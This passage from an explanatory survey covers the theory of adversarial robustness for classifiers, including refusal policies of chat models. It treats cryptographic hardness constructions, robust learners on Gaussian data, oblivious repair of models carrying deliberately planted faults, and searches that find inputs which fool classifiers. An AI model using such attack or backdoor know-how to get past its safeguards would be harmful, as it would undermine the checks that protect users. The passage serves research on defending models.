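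This result needs no unproved assumption, but no fast process can produce the examples because making one requires computing g(x). Degwekar and colleagues avoid this with a one-way permutation, a one-way function that shuffles the strings of a given length. To make an example, they pick a random string z, apply the permutation, and attach a bit of information about z that is hard to guess from the result. This is fast because they already know z, but the proof again depends on a cryptographic assumption.

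### Noisy linear equations

The third construction by Degwekar and colleagues needs no added label, because the attack itself makes the task hard. It uses the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem, in which a learner has to recover an unknown string of bits from parity checks. Each check shows whether the number of ones among certain bits is even or odd, but a random share of the answers is wrong. If all the answers were right, the learner could recover the string with Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, but no fast method is known for the noisy problem.

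To build the task:

1. Choose n secret "light" checks, each covering an odd number of bits, about √n/3 of them.
2. Combine them with n random checks to produce 2n checks that look entirely random.
3. For the first class, draw random strings of 8n bits for which every check comes out even. For the second class, draw strings in the same way and flip every bit.

Without an attacker, a learner can master this task. Adding two strings of the first class bit by bit gives another of that class, so after enough examples the learner can generate as many new ones as needed. It can also use Gaussian elimination to classify every unaltered string correctly.

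Suppose n is a million, so each string has 8 million bits and each light check covers 331 of them. All the light checks come out even for the first class and odd for the second. Flipping one bit changes only the checks that cover it, and there are almost certainly no more than 331 of those. An attacker who flips 1,000 bits therefore changes at most 331,000 of the million checks, and a majority vote still gives the right class.

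A learner can find valid checks too, but they are typically heavy, covering about half the bits. If the attacker flips 331 random bits, each heavy check is as likely to fail as to pass. Under the LPN assumption, no fast learner does better than chance on the altered strings, although the attacker has changed only 0.004% of the bits in each.

The difficulty of finding the light checks depends heavily on the input size, n. If n were 10,000, each light check would cover only 31 bits, and a single run of Gaussian elimination on the known checks would probably reveal about a dozen of them. With n at a million, the same search would take around 10³³ runs.

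With more noise, this task also belongs to world 2. If the attacker may flip a tenth of the bits in a codeword from a random code, a slow classifier still succeeds. Degwekar and colleagues assume that a fast classifier fails, even when given polynomial-length advice about the code that was computed beforehand with unlimited time.

They also give a version based on learning with errors, where each entry is a whole number below some large q and the attacker may shift every entry slightly. This is closer to faint noise on an image than flipping bits is. With the trapdoor, a fast classifier withstands shifts of up to q/4m in each of the m entries. A slow classifier could withstand shifts of a constant fraction of q.

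A chat model can write convincing harmful and harmless requests, but this task shows that being able to generate examples doesn't always mean being able to tell them apart under attack. The two cases differ, though, because a chat model that gives a working answer to a harmful request has understood it, whereas a fast learner in the LPN task can't recover the original string from the altered one.

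### Attacks chosen after training

These tasks all fix in advance what the attacker may change. Döttling and colleagues constructed a task in which the attacker's options become clear only after training. In a simplified version, each example contains three copies of its label, each encrypted under a different, enormous key. The attacker can replace one of the copies.

A model that stores all three keys can decrypt every copy and take a majority vote. A model with room for only one key is also safe if its developer knows which copies the attacker can't touch. But if the attacker chooses a copy after training, it can replace the one this model can decrypt, and the model will be wrong every time. In this task, robustness requires a larger model. Chat developers similarly train against today's attacks without knowing what people will try next, although nothing suggests that each new kind of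 attack requires a huge amount of extra storage.

### How secure the assumptions are

| Assumption | What it supports | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some functions are hard to compute on average | No fast classifier withstands changes to an eighth of the bits | Proved by counting |
| One-way functions exist | A fast classifier withstands changes to an eighth of the bits, but no fast learner finds it | Unproved; true if any of the assumptions below is true |
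| LPN with little noise | The same, for about √n changed bits | No published polynomial-time attack |
| LPN with a constant share of errors, after unlimited preparation | No fast classifier withstands changes to a tenth of the bits | No published polynomial-time attack; less studied |
| Learning with errors | A fast classifier withstands small shifts of every entry, but no fast learner finds it | No published polynomial-time attack, including by quantum computer |
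| Quadratic residuosity | The 2018 generator task | No published fast attack by ordinary computer; a large quantum computer would break it |

A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P differs from NP, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The evidence so far that they exist is that people have tried and failed to invert many candidate functions. The task built from one-way functions is the safest of the cryptographic ones because it stays hard if even one candidate is truly one-way.

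The best attacks Degwekar and colleagues list for LPN with a constant error rate take time 2 to the power of roughly n/log n, and somewhat longer if the attacker has only polynomially many equations. The problem becomes easy when the error rate falls below about log n/n. The task with light checks uses an error rate proportional to 1/√n, which is safely above that limit only when n is large.

Learning with errors has better theoretical support because, like the noisy hidden-direction problem, it has a proven link to worst-case lattice problems. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2025) calls that link strong evidence of its difficulty. The equations in this task have unstructured random coefficients, so Anthropic's November 2026 result on structured lattices doesn't break it.

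### Robust learning or new cryptography

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse, which they call a win-win result. One-way functions exist if there is a task where some classifier is right on at least 90% of each class whatever the attacker does, but a single fast attacker holds every fast learner to at most 60%.

When the attacker alters random examples of both classes, the altered classes hardly overlap, because the robust classifier can still tell them apart. No fast algorithm can, however. We can define a function that takes a class and all the random choices used to draw and alter an example, and outputs the altered example. Inverting this function would reveal the class, so no fast algorithm can invert it. Standard techniques turn this into a one-way function.

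Some tasks would even yield a form of public-key encryption, provided that a learner can generate fresh examples and someone can create the task together with its robust classifier. To send a 0 or a 1, the sender draws an example of the matching class and runs the attacker on it. The recipient decrypts the attacker's output with the robust classifier. The LPN task is essentially an encryption scheme that Michael Alekhnovich published in 2003.

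So either fast robust learning is possible for a task, or the task provides new cryptography. This is why Degwekar and colleagues were optimistic that natural tasks are in world 5. Their argument is reasonable but covers fewer cases than it first seems to.

Part of the problem is that photographs come from cameras, whereas the theorem requires a fast algorithm to produce the examples, because a one-way function must be fast to compute. Without this requirement, the task based on g, which needs no assumption, would prove that one-way functions exist. An image generator could perhaps replace the camera, if its pictures were similar enough to real ones. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) has the same difficulty with the source of examples in a related theorem, and says it is unclear whether pseudorandom generators follow when drawing examples requires access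 to the task.

### Attackers who adapt to the model

The theorem also requires a universal attacker, whose alterations defeat every fast learner without being tailored to a particular classifier. Erasing a label bit is universal in this sense. Real attackers are usually adaptive, meaning they study one model and search for inputs that it gets wrong. Degwekar and colleagues say they don't know whether a task on which only adaptive attackers succeed would yield one-way functions.

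If every classifier that runs in time T has weaknesses that a fast attacker can find, then some single attacker defeats all of these classifiers. But this attacker may need much more time than T, whereas encrypting a message must take less effort than breaking the encryption. The result therefore provides only part of what is needed to build encryption.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) make the tradeoff more precise in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* They let an attacker submit any inputs that the defender can't distinguish from ordinary ones. They prove that every learnable classification task has either a defence or a single attack that fools all defenders, as long as the stronger side has roughly the square of the other side's computing resources. For example, an attacker with 10²⁰ units of computing would face defenders with fewer than about 10¹⁰.

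Their proof treats the contest as a game in which each side chooses from all programs of limited size. One side must have a good strategy that mixes only a few programs, and a single larger program can carry out the mixture. This explains why universal attacks may be common, but it doesn't support the optimistic reading, because the related theorem from 2024 derives cryptography only from attackers no larger than the defenders they fool. Every computationally feasible defence could therefore fail on a task that still yields no cryptography.

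The theorem's definition of a hard task requires that learners stay close to chance, which excludes more cases. Adversarially trained networks classify CIFAR-10 photographs under attack far better than chance, so that task doesn't qualify. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether the remaining errors are easy to remove.

### Hard problems inside natural tasks

A natural task might also contain a hidden cryptographic problem. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) surveys results showing that even simple types of rules can contain one. If factoring is hard, no fast algorithm can learn every rule made from "and", "or" and "not". If a certain lattice problem is hard, the same is true of rules that answer "yes" when each of several weighted sums exceeds its cutoff. A refusal policy could easily have that form, with one sum for how dangerous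 the information is and another for how specific the request is.

These results hold for the worst distribution of inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that such a bound is only as strong as its cryptographic assumption and the distribution that the encryption scheme generates. Real requests don't come from an encryption scheme, so the results show that simple rules can be hard to learn, but they don't show that refusals are hard to learn.

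Learning can also be hard without producing any cryptography. A cryptographic proof gives a way to draw hard tasks at random, which isn't needed to show that some task is hard. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) uses NP-hardness, a worst-case assumption, to derive limits on fast learning from few examples. Photographs might therefore contain no cryptography and still be hard to learn robustly from the available data.

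Hard cases can also be too rare to affect whether a classifier meets the definition. The definition requires robustness on only 99% of each class, so a classifier can meet it and still fail on every input of some kind that makes up 0.1% of the data. Adding faint noise to an ordinary photograph won't produce such inputs, but a chat model's user can submit them repeatedly.

Scrambled computer programs are a plausible example. Someone could ask an AI agent to run one on a server, and deciding whether the program is harmful may be as hard as breaking a cipher. Unlike a chat model given an encrypted question, the agent can do what the user wants without understanding the program. Refusing every program it can't analyse would be robust, but the agent would then also refuse harmless ones, such as commercial software scrambled to deter copying.

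## Gaussian data: robust classifiers that can be learned or repaired efficiently

Researchers designed the tasks in the last two sections to make robust learning hard. On Gaussian data, robust learning is possible in polynomial time whenever a rule with a small boundary fits the data. The algorithms are far too slow to use, but ordinary learning with the same guarantee is about as slow, so robustness isn't the main reason.

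### Why an accurate polynomial can be fragile

The standard method for Gaussian data with imperfect labels is polynomial regression. Each label is 1 for "refuse" or 0 for "comply". Among polynomials up to some fixed degree, the learner finds the p with the smallest average gap between p(x) and the label. It then picks a cutoff between 0 and 1 and refuses wherever p(x) exceeds it.

Suppose the best rule has boundary constant K, meaning that for every r, at most a fraction Kr of inputs lie within distance r of its boundary. A flat cut has a K of at most 0.8. Averaging the rule's answers over random noise with standard deviation σ in each direction changes them by about Kσ on average, because the noise matters only near the boundary. The averaged rule has no fine detail, so a polynomial of degree about 1/σ² can match it closely. For an error of ε, σ can be about ε/K, so the degree is about K²/ε²,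 or about 100 when K = 1 and ε = 0.1.

Robustness therefore makes a rule easier to learn, but the learned classifier may not be robust itself. Regression penalizes only the average error, so it could output a polynomial as fragile as the earlier product of 100 numbers, which is a polynomial of degree 100.

A learner restricted to flat cuts would automatically be robust. But the fastest one Lange and Vasilyan cite for Gaussian data takes about n^(1/ε⁴) time on inputs of n numbers, compared with n^(1/ε²) for regression. They wanted a learner that runs as fast as regression and produces a classifier as robust as a flat cut.

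### Linear classifiers: constrain, round, correct

Their algorithm adds three things to regression:

1. It restricts the polynomial in two ways. Random noise ten times as large as r in each direction must seldom change the decision, and very few inputs may be isolated, meaning that most of their noisy copies get the opposite decision.
2. It turns the polynomial into yes-or-no decisions. A single cutoff might be accurate but too sensitive to noise, or the reverse, so the algorithm finds a weighted mixture of four cutoffs that meets all the requirements. It then divides the space into four slabs along a random direction and uses one cutoff in each.
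3. It applies a local corrector within each slab. The corrector samples noisy copies of an input and flips the decision if a large majority disagree with it.

Suppose the uncorrected classifier refuses an input x and at least 90% of its noisy copies, but an attacker finds a point z within distance r of x that the classifier accepts. Because the noise is ten times larger than r, the distributions of noisy copies around x and z differ by only about 4%. The classifier therefore refuses at least 86% of the copies of z, and the corrector changes the decision at z to "refuse". After correction, the classifier refuses everything within r of x. The restriction on noise ensures that most inputs are like x.

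The corrector does little harm to linear rules. A point on either side of a flat boundary has at least half of its noisy copies on the same side, so the true rule has no isolated points for the corrector to overturn. But if the correct answer is "refuse" only between two parallel boundaries r/100 apart, every point between them is isolated, and the corrector erases the refusal region.

The final classifier's error is within a constant times ε of the best linear classifier's, and its boundary volume is at most a constant times (r + ε). The running time is about the same as for ordinary regression. The method also works for other distributions with a single broad peak and light tails, including the uniform distribution over a cube.

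### An extra coordinate that stands for distance

In November 2026, Lange and colleagues extended the result from flat cuts to every rule with a small boundary constant on Gaussian data. They started from an idealized form of adversarial training. The polynomial should fit the labels and vary little within distance r of a typical input, so that moving the input within that distance can cross few cutoffs. Suitable polynomials exist, but the learner can't check the limit on variation directly, because maximizing a polynomial over a ball is NP-hard in general.

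They therefore gave the polynomial one more input, a, and called the result Q(x, a). The prediction is Q(x, 0). For positive a, Q(x, a) should be at least as high as every prediction within distance a of x, and for negative a, at least as low as every prediction within distance |a| of x.

The training data contain no distances to the boundary, but the learner can impose a self-consistency condition:

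‖∇ₓQ(x, a)‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

The left side is the fastest rate at which Q changes as x moves, and the right side is the rate at which Q rises with a. Suppose z is within distance r of x. Along the straight line from (x, r) to (z, 0), the first coordinate moves by at most one unit for every unit that a falls. The fall in a lowers Q by at least as much as the movement in the first coordinate can raise it, so Q(z, 0) is at most Q(x, r). The same argument, starting from (x, −r), shows that Q(z, 0) is at least Q(x, −r).

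Every prediction within the attacker's reach therefore lies between Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r). If the cutoff lies outside that interval, no perturbation of length r can change the decision. The learner requires the interval to be short only on average, so the polynomial can still change sharply near the boundary. The requirements are convex, so standard optimization methods can find the best Q.

An accurate polynomial might not satisfy the condition exactly everywhere, so Lange and colleagues allow extremely small violations on average and then blur Q with random noise. This turns the average bound into one that holds, with a small margin, around all but a small share of inputs.

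Rounding Q to a decision requires a cutoff, which could be picked at random between 0 and 1. If the prediction is 0.9 and the correct label is 1, a tenth of the possible cutoffs give the wrong decision. If the interval runs from 0.85 to 0.95, a tenth of them are at risk from an attacker. Both shares are small on average, but a single cutoff may not keep both errors and risky inputs low. The algorithm therefore uses a mixture of three cutoffs. It divides the space into strips with at most 24 parallel cuts, so that each cutoff applies to the right share of its errors and its risky inputs.

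The final classifier's boundary volume is at most a constant times Kr, and its error is within ε of the error of the best rule with boundary constant K. Lange and colleagues credit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with proposing the extra coordinate and the argument for the strips. They also extend the theorem to a wider family of bell-shaped distributions, assuming an approximation result that Pierre Bizeul and Boaz Klartag have announced.

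### What "efficient" means here

Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the running time is n raised to the power

K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴.

With K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the first term is 100. The second is 1 when r = 0.01, 100 when r = 0.1, and 10,000 when r = 1. A polynomial of degree 100 in the 150,528 numbers of a 224 by 224 colour image has about 10³⁶⁰ coefficients, which is too many to write down.

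For fixed K and ε, this is still polynomial time, so the task belongs in world 5 if some rule with a small boundary fits the data well enough. This is almost exactly the case mentioned at the start, where an algorithm takes n¹⁰⁰ steps and is useless in practice.

Requiring robustness adds little to this computation when r is small. The best known lower bound for statistical query algorithms has an exponent proportional to K²/ε² even when the learned classifier doesn't have to be robust. The standard is demanding because the learner has to do almost as well as the best rule however the wrong labels are arranged. For flat cuts, Lange and Vasilyan cite earlier work that gives an efficient robust learner, provided any wrong labels are random.

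The boundary constant also determines which kinds of rules are feasible. The kind of policy described earlier, which refuses when each of m weighted sums exceeds its cutoff, can be intractable to learn on a badly chosen distribution. On Gaussian data, however, K grows only like √(log m), so the exponent of the running time rises slowly as conditions are added. If the policy may combine the m comparisons in any way, K can grow in proportion to m. Ten comparisons and an error of 0.1 then give an exponent of around 10,000. For convex regions in general, K can grow like n^(1/4), and the running time is no longer polynomial.

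### Why concentration of measure doesn't forbid this

If a classifier errs on 1% of Gaussian inputs, half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error. The new theorem concerns smaller distances. It applies when K is at least 1 and the radius r is at most 1/K, so r never exceeds 1.

At such radii, the isoperimetric inequality makes only a little robust error unavoidable. If a rule gives each decision to half of the inputs, its boundary volume must be at least about 0.8r when r is small. The algorithm achieves a boundary volume of a constant times r when K is 1, which matches this lower bound up to a constant factor.

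The constant in the proof is fairly large. The 24 cuts between strips alone could add about 19r to the boundary volume, so the proof guarantees nothing once r exceeds about 0.05. For our image-sized list, that is 0.013% of a typical input's length. A real run might need fewer cuts. If some rule in the class fits the labels perfectly, a single cutoff replaces the strips, but the proof's other constants remain.

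### Removing faults without finding them

Developers often start with a trained model and would rather repair it than train a new one. Testing the model first may not help, because it can be computationally infeasible to tell whether a classifier is robust without examining its internals.

Lange and Vasilyan avoid this problem for their own classifiers, which have a known structure. For each input, a user can run a check that passes only if every point within distance r gets the same decision, and most inputs pass. The user doesn't have to trust the trainer's claims about robustness, but still has to test the classifier's accuracy. The check is fully reliable under a standard conjecture about randomness in computing. Without the conjecture, a version in which the user helps construct the classifier has a small chance of failing.

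A repair that works whether or not a model has a fault makes it unnecessary to detect one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. The paper is about faults that a dishonest developer plants deliberately, but its method assumes only that the model is accurate on average, so it also removes accidental weak spots.

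The idea comes from work in the 1980s on self-correcting programs. Suppose a program for adding whole numbers, where totals wrap around at some large limit, is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, we can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. The chance that at least one of the three calls is wrong is at most 45%. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the program is always wrong about x + y itself.

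Goldwasser and colleagues do something similar for models whose correct output is close to a linear function of the input. To find the output for an input x, they draw two random inputs on a straight line with x, each of which looks like an ordinary input on its own. They query the model at both, extend the line through the two outputs to x, repeat the process and take the median. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the method needs no new labelled data, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes about n examples.

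Randomized smoothing queries the model at points near x, so a dishonest developer can defeat it by corrupting the model's outputs everywhere around x, without noticeably reducing average accuracy. The new method queries the model at points that are typically far from x, where it is probably right.

This makes the repair very sensitive to small errors. In high dimensions, the two random inputs are usually much closer to each other than to x, so extending the line magnifies any error by a factor proportional to n. For inputs of 10,000 numbers, the basic version guarantees an answer within 0.1 only if the model is within 0.0000005 of a linear function on most inputs. If the noise in the correct outputs is random, an improved version reduces the factor to about n^0.9.

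Goldwasser and colleagues also repair models of yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. They use the model to find which patterns in the input matter, then re-estimate each pattern's weight on fresh data. The repaired model is almost independent of the original, so a planted fault cannot carry over.

These results require the correct answers to have a simple algebraic form, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that no such repair can work for every distribution. Refusals have no known structure of this kind, so nobody can tell whether a request for bomb-making instructions is harmful by combining a model's decisions about random other requests.

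The algorithm of Lange and colleagues can also repair an untrusted classifier on Gaussian data. One generates fresh Gaussian inputs, labels them with the untrusted classifier, and learns a replacement from those labels. The replacement is robust whether or not the original was, and it mostly agrees with the original if the original was close to a rule with a small boundary. The repair takes as long as learning from scratch but needs no human labels.

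### Repair on any distribution, at a smaller radius

At a June 2026 workshop of STOC, a theory of computing conference, Manolis Zampetakis presented a form of repair that assumes nothing about how the data are distributed. *Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry* (Zampetakis, 2026) gives the example of a bank that has bought a classifier for loan applications and wants to know whether it is safe to use. The bank can query the classifier on any input and has a sample of real applications. The procedure must either reject the classifier as too risky or return a robust version that makes nearly the same decisions. If the original has a small boundary, the procedure must accept it.

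This holds for any distribution, but the guaranteed radius shrinks. Lange and colleagues report that if few inputs lie within distance r of the original classifier's boundary, the repaired classifier is robust only within a radius of about r/√n. They also report that, in general, no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

For a 224 by 224 colour image, √n is 388. If each colour value lies between 0 and 1 and the original classifier has few inputs within distance 1 of its boundary, the repaired classifier is robust at a radius of about 0.0026. The smallest change an ordinary image file can record is one step in one colour value, or 0.0039. Ignoring constants, the guarantee would therefore cover no change that the file can record.

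Random noise gives some intuition for the loss. Noise of size s in each direction has total length about s√n, but a vote over noisy copies of an input gives a safe radius of only about s. If the classifier is known to behave well only within distance r of real inputs, the noise must stay within that distance, which limits s, and so the safe radius, to about r/√n. Larger noise is harmless on Gaussian data, because adding Gaussian noise to a Gaussian input and rescaling slightly gives another ordinary input. Noisy copies of other data may be unlike anything in the sample.

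The repaired classifier may also have to disagree with the original on a share of inputs that depends on the size of the boundary. Zampetakis and his coauthors prove that this limit on accuracy essentially cannot be improved for small boundaries in general. If the boundary is also smooth, the repaired classifier can be made as accurate as desired.

### How far images and refusals are from these assumptions

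Robustness is easier in principle for images than for Gaussian data. Mahloujifar and colleagues took a set containing 5.14% of CIFAR-10 photographs and extended it to include everything within a distance of 0.49, and it grew to only 5.83%. On standard Gaussian data, any set of that size would grow to at least 12.7%. This comparison understates the difference, because pixel values between 0 and 1 vary less than Gaussian values with standard deviation 1, so the same distance is a larger change for a photograph.

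Image classes may also have gaps between them, which Gaussian data lack. According to *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), an image classifier that is both accurate and robust exists if the available examples are representative of the classes.

Classifiers on Gaussian data also can't be robust at the radii that matter for images, unless they strongly favour one class. A common limit lets an attack change each colour value of a pixel by up to 8/255, which allows a change of total length about 12 in a 224 by 224 colour image. On Gaussian data, a change of that length is enough to flip the decision of any evenly balanced classifier on almost every input. If models are ever robust to such changes, it will be because images are not Gaussian, so these theorems can't explain it.

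But without the Gaussian assumption, a polynomial-time algorithm is no longer guaranteed. The hidden-subspace task of Bubeck and colleagues lacks this guarantee even though there are gaps between its classes. So does a task that Lange and colleagues describe, in which the data are codewords of an error-correcting code. The codewords are far apart, so any labelling of them is robust, but there can be exponentially many, and knowing the label of one doesn't help predict the others. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* proves that if an attack counts as successful when the decision at the altered point is wrong, only trivial families of rules are efficiently learnable under every distribution.

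Applying the Gaussian theorem to a model's internal features, which could be closer to Gaussian than the pixels are, would guarantee robustness only to small changes in those features. An attacker changes the pixels, and adversarial examples exist partly because a tiny change in pixels can cause a large change in features.

The rarity of harmful requests is another difficulty for refusals. Suppose one input in a thousand is harmful. A model that never refuses has an error of 0.1% and no decision boundary, so it satisfies the theorem with ε = 0.1. Ruling it out would require ε below 0.001, which would make the exponent around a million. A developer could train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, but that mixture would have to be Gaussian for the theorem to apply.

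The theorem also guarantees only that the learned classifier will do nearly as well as the best rule with a small boundary. Nobody has measured the boundary constant of a good refusal policy, and there is no agreed measure of distance between texts to use. If harmful and harmless requests are often close together, even the best rule with a small boundary may make many mistakes, and so would the robust classifier that the algorithm learns.

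## Attackers with limited computing, and systems that may decline to answer

So far, a classifier has counted as fragile if a wrongly handled input exists near an ordinary one. But an attacker also has to find that input. Encryption relies on this difference, since the right key exists but no real computer could try every key to find it. A model might be safe in the same way even in world 1, where every classifier has errors near many ordinary inputs.

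### Robustness as a game

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, define this kind of safety as a game between a challenger and an attacker:

1. The challenger draws training examples and trains a classifier h.
2. The challenger draws a new input x with correct label y, and gives both to the attacker.
3. The attacker may query h on any inputs and draw more examples, and then returns an input x′.

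The classifier can output a label or a special symbol, ⋆, which means the input looks tampered with. An attacker who changes x wins if x′ is within the allowed distance and h(x′) is neither y nor ⋆. An attacker who returns x unchanged wins if h(x) is anything other than y, including ⋆. False alarms on unchanged inputs count as errors because otherwise a classifier that rejected everything would be perfect.

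The classifier is computationally robust with risk R if every polynomial-time attacker wins with probability at most R plus an amount that shrinks faster than every fixed power of 1/n, where n is the size of the input. If the challenger's steps are fast, anyone who claims to have a better attack can prove it by playing the game.

### Signing every input

A digital signature is a short string computed from a message with a private signing key. Anyone with the matching verification key can check the signature, but it is infeasible to produce a valid one for a new message without the signing key. Signature schemes exist if one-way functions do, although the very short signatures in this construction need a somewhat stronger assumption.

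Garg and colleagues start with any task and any classifier for it, however fragile, and attach a signature to each input. The new classifier checks the signature, outputs ⋆ (declines to answer) if the check fails, and otherwise gives the old classifier's answer. An attacker who changes only the signature gains nothing, because the old classifier still receives the same input. Changing the input requires a valid signature for the new input, which a polynomial-time attacker can't forge. An attacker with unlimited computing can find an input that the old classifier misclassifies and then try every possible signature until one passes.

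However, the new classifier needs the verification key, and a learner in the standard setting receives only examples. If it could be given extra information, it could just as well be given a robust classifier. Garg and colleagues therefore create a new pair of keys for every input and attach the verification key to the input itself. An attacker could then sign the altered picture with a key of their own and swap in the matching verification key. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues encode the verification key with an error-correcting code, so that replacing it takes more changes than the attacker is allowed.

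For example, suppose the old classifier errs on 1% of pictures, and flipping 100 bits is enough to fool it on 90%. Suppose also that the signature is 512 bits long, and that the verification key is spread over 80,000 bits so that the classifier can recover it after any 10,000 changes. A polynomial-time attacker who may flip 10,000 bits anywhere in the input still wins only about 1% of the time, while an unlimited attacker wins 90% of the time with at most 612 flips.

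The old classifier is no less fragile than before, and the protection comes entirely from not using it on altered inputs. Applying the same wrapper to the world 4 tasks from earlier sections gives a task on which no fast learner can withstand attackers with unlimited computing, although some classifier withstands polynomial-time attackers.

### When the system must always answer

A car that reads traffic signs can't respond to a suspicious sign with ⋆. For such cases, Garg and colleagues give a second construction, with two labels and no way to abstain. Each input contains a message, a verification key, and n copies of a short string. The string is a valid signature of the message if the label is 1, and a random string that isn't a valid signature if the label is 0. Error-correcting codes protect the message and the key. The classifier answers 1 if at least one of the n copies is valid.

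An attacker can turn a 1 into a 0 only by damaging all n copies, which exceeds the allowed number of changes. Turning a 0 into a 1 takes just one valid signature, but an attacker with limited computing cannot feasibly forge one. An attacker with unlimited computing can forge one and overwrite a single copy with it. This changes the answer on every input with label 0, which is half of all inputs, so the classifier does no better than random guessing.

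This construction gives up generality. The first one could wrap any existing task, whereas here the label is simply whether the signature is valid.

### A gap between attackers requires hard problems

Both constructions assume that forging signatures is hard. Garg and colleagues also proved a converse, so some assumption of this kind is necessary.

Suppose polynomial-time attackers win the game 1% of the time and unlimited attackers win 90% of the time. If h is fast and the distance is easy to check, then after the game's first two steps we can write the question "is there an input within the allowed distance of x that h gets wrong?" as a logical formula. The formula has a solution at least 90% of the time, but no fast algorithm finds one more than about 1% of the time. Bundling many such formulas together produces puzzles that almost always have a solution but that fast algorithms almost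 never solve.

Such puzzles can't exist if P equals NP. So if examples are easy to generate, proving that a model has this kind of protection would also prove that P differs from NP. For now, a developer could at best hope for a proof that relies on an unproved assumption, as the security proofs for most encryption do.

Garg and colleagues leave open whether the gap would also yield one-way functions. The difficulty is that whoever generates one of these puzzles doesn't know its solution, whereas someone who evaluates a one-way function starts from the solution.

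### When nearby errors are easy to find

Limiting the attacker's computing doesn't help much on some data. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) studied inputs made of independent parts and measured distance by the number of parts changed. Concentration of measure already implied that most such inputs have errors nearby, and the paper showed that a polynomial-time search can find those errors.

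The search goes through the input one part at a time. At each part, it estimates the chance of ending in an error by trying many random completions of the remaining parts. If some value for the current part would raise that chance by at least a threshold τ, the search uses it. If the existing value would lower the chance by at least τ, the search replaces it. Otherwise it leaves the part alone. The untouched parts each move the chance only slightly, and these movements mostly cancel. Each replacement either raises the chance by at least τ or avoids a drop that large, so about 1/τ replacements are enough to push the chance close to 1.

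If the classifier errs on a share μ of inputs, the search reaches an error from a share ρ of them by changing, on average, at most

(2/μ) · √(n · ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

parts. For a 224 by 224 colour image with μ = 1% and ρ = 99%, this comes to about 179,000 changes, which is more than the 150,528 numbers in the image. The bound on the running time grows like n¹², or about 10⁶² for an image of this size. The theorem therefore says nothing useful about inputs of this size.

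Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, removed most of the first weakness by judging each change by how many times it multiplies the chance of an error. Raising that chance from 0.01% to 0.02% adds very little, but it doubles the chance. In an idealized version with exact probabilities, the search always reaches an error and changes at most √(2n · ln(1/μ)) parts on average. That limit is about 1,180 numbers (0.8%) for the image, and 96 words for the earlier example of prompts made of 1,000 independent words. The polynomial-time version matches this limit up to a constant factor and works even when the error rate is as low as one over a fixed power of n.

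These results don't contradict the signature construction, because the parts of a signed input aren't independent. Changing one bit of the picture changes which signatures are valid, and random completions would almost never include a valid one.

Real pictures and prompts don't have independent parts. Etesami and colleagues also cover sequences in which each part depends on the earlier ones, as words do, but in that case the attacker overrides a few words while the text is being written, and the rest follows from the altered beginning. The finished text may have little in common with the original, so the attack isn't a small edit to an existing prompt. They also say their attacks don't rule out robust classifiers for images or voice.

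Errors in neural networks seem to be easy to find by default. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that in two-layer networks with random weights, one step along the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest, is almost always enough to flip the decision on a given input. The step's length is about 1/√n of the input's length, or 0.26% for our image. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends this kind of result to a broader range of networks. These networks are untrained, so the theorems don't describe a chat model, but they suggest that a model's errors will be hard to find only if someone designs it that way.

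### Smaller models and slower answers

Limiting the attacker's computing can also reduce the size of the model needed. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which each input contains two copies of its label, a single bit. One copy is signed. The other is masked using a long secret string P, which is the same for every input. Each input selects random positions in P, and the bit is flipped if P has an odd number of ones at those positions.

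Against a polynomial-time attacker, a small model can rely on the signed copy. Even after tampering, a suitable code lets the model recover a short list of candidates, of which only the original has a valid signature. The model therefore always answers correctly and never needs ⋆. An attacker with unlimited computing can add the opposite bit with a forged signature, and then only the masked copy is useful. Reading that copy requires a model large enough to store most of P. So a model of fixed size is enough against polynomial-time attackers, but against unlimited attackers the model must grow as fast as any chosen power of the problem's size. The inputs can stay much shorter than P.

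Defenders can also choose when to do their computing. Gluch and colleagues constructed a task on which computing after a request arrives provably gives robustness that a fixed, fast model can't have, assuming several cryptographic tools are secure. Each input is a certificate that someone has reached step ℓ of a long calculation that nobody can substantially speed up. A correct answer is a certificate for step ℓ + √ℓ or later.

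Leaving out some technical factors, suppose training can run for at most 10¹² steps. The attacker takes the finished model and repeatedly feeds its answers back into it. If every answer were correct, about two million rounds would take the calculation past step 10¹², farther than training could have reached, so the model must fail at some point. The attacker encrypts the input on which it failed, which hides the step number, and the defender can't distinguish this input from ordinary encrypted ones. A defender who computes after seeing the input can continue the calculation from there for about a million steps, which the encryption allows without revealing the contents. A fixed model can't do the same because the theorem requires it to answer in far fewer steps.

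This separation requires questions with many valid answers. For yes-or-no decisions, if a slow computation disagrees with a fast model, one of them must be wrong, so a fixed defence can include both and flag disagreements. This check doesn't work when many answers are valid, because two different answers can both be correct. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a bare decision to refuse, though writing a helpful answer that leaves out the dangerous details is closer to the kind of task it does cover. The defence in the proof also doesn't use the trained model when it answers, so it is a poor model of a chat system that reasons for longer.

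### Refusing whatever looks tampered with

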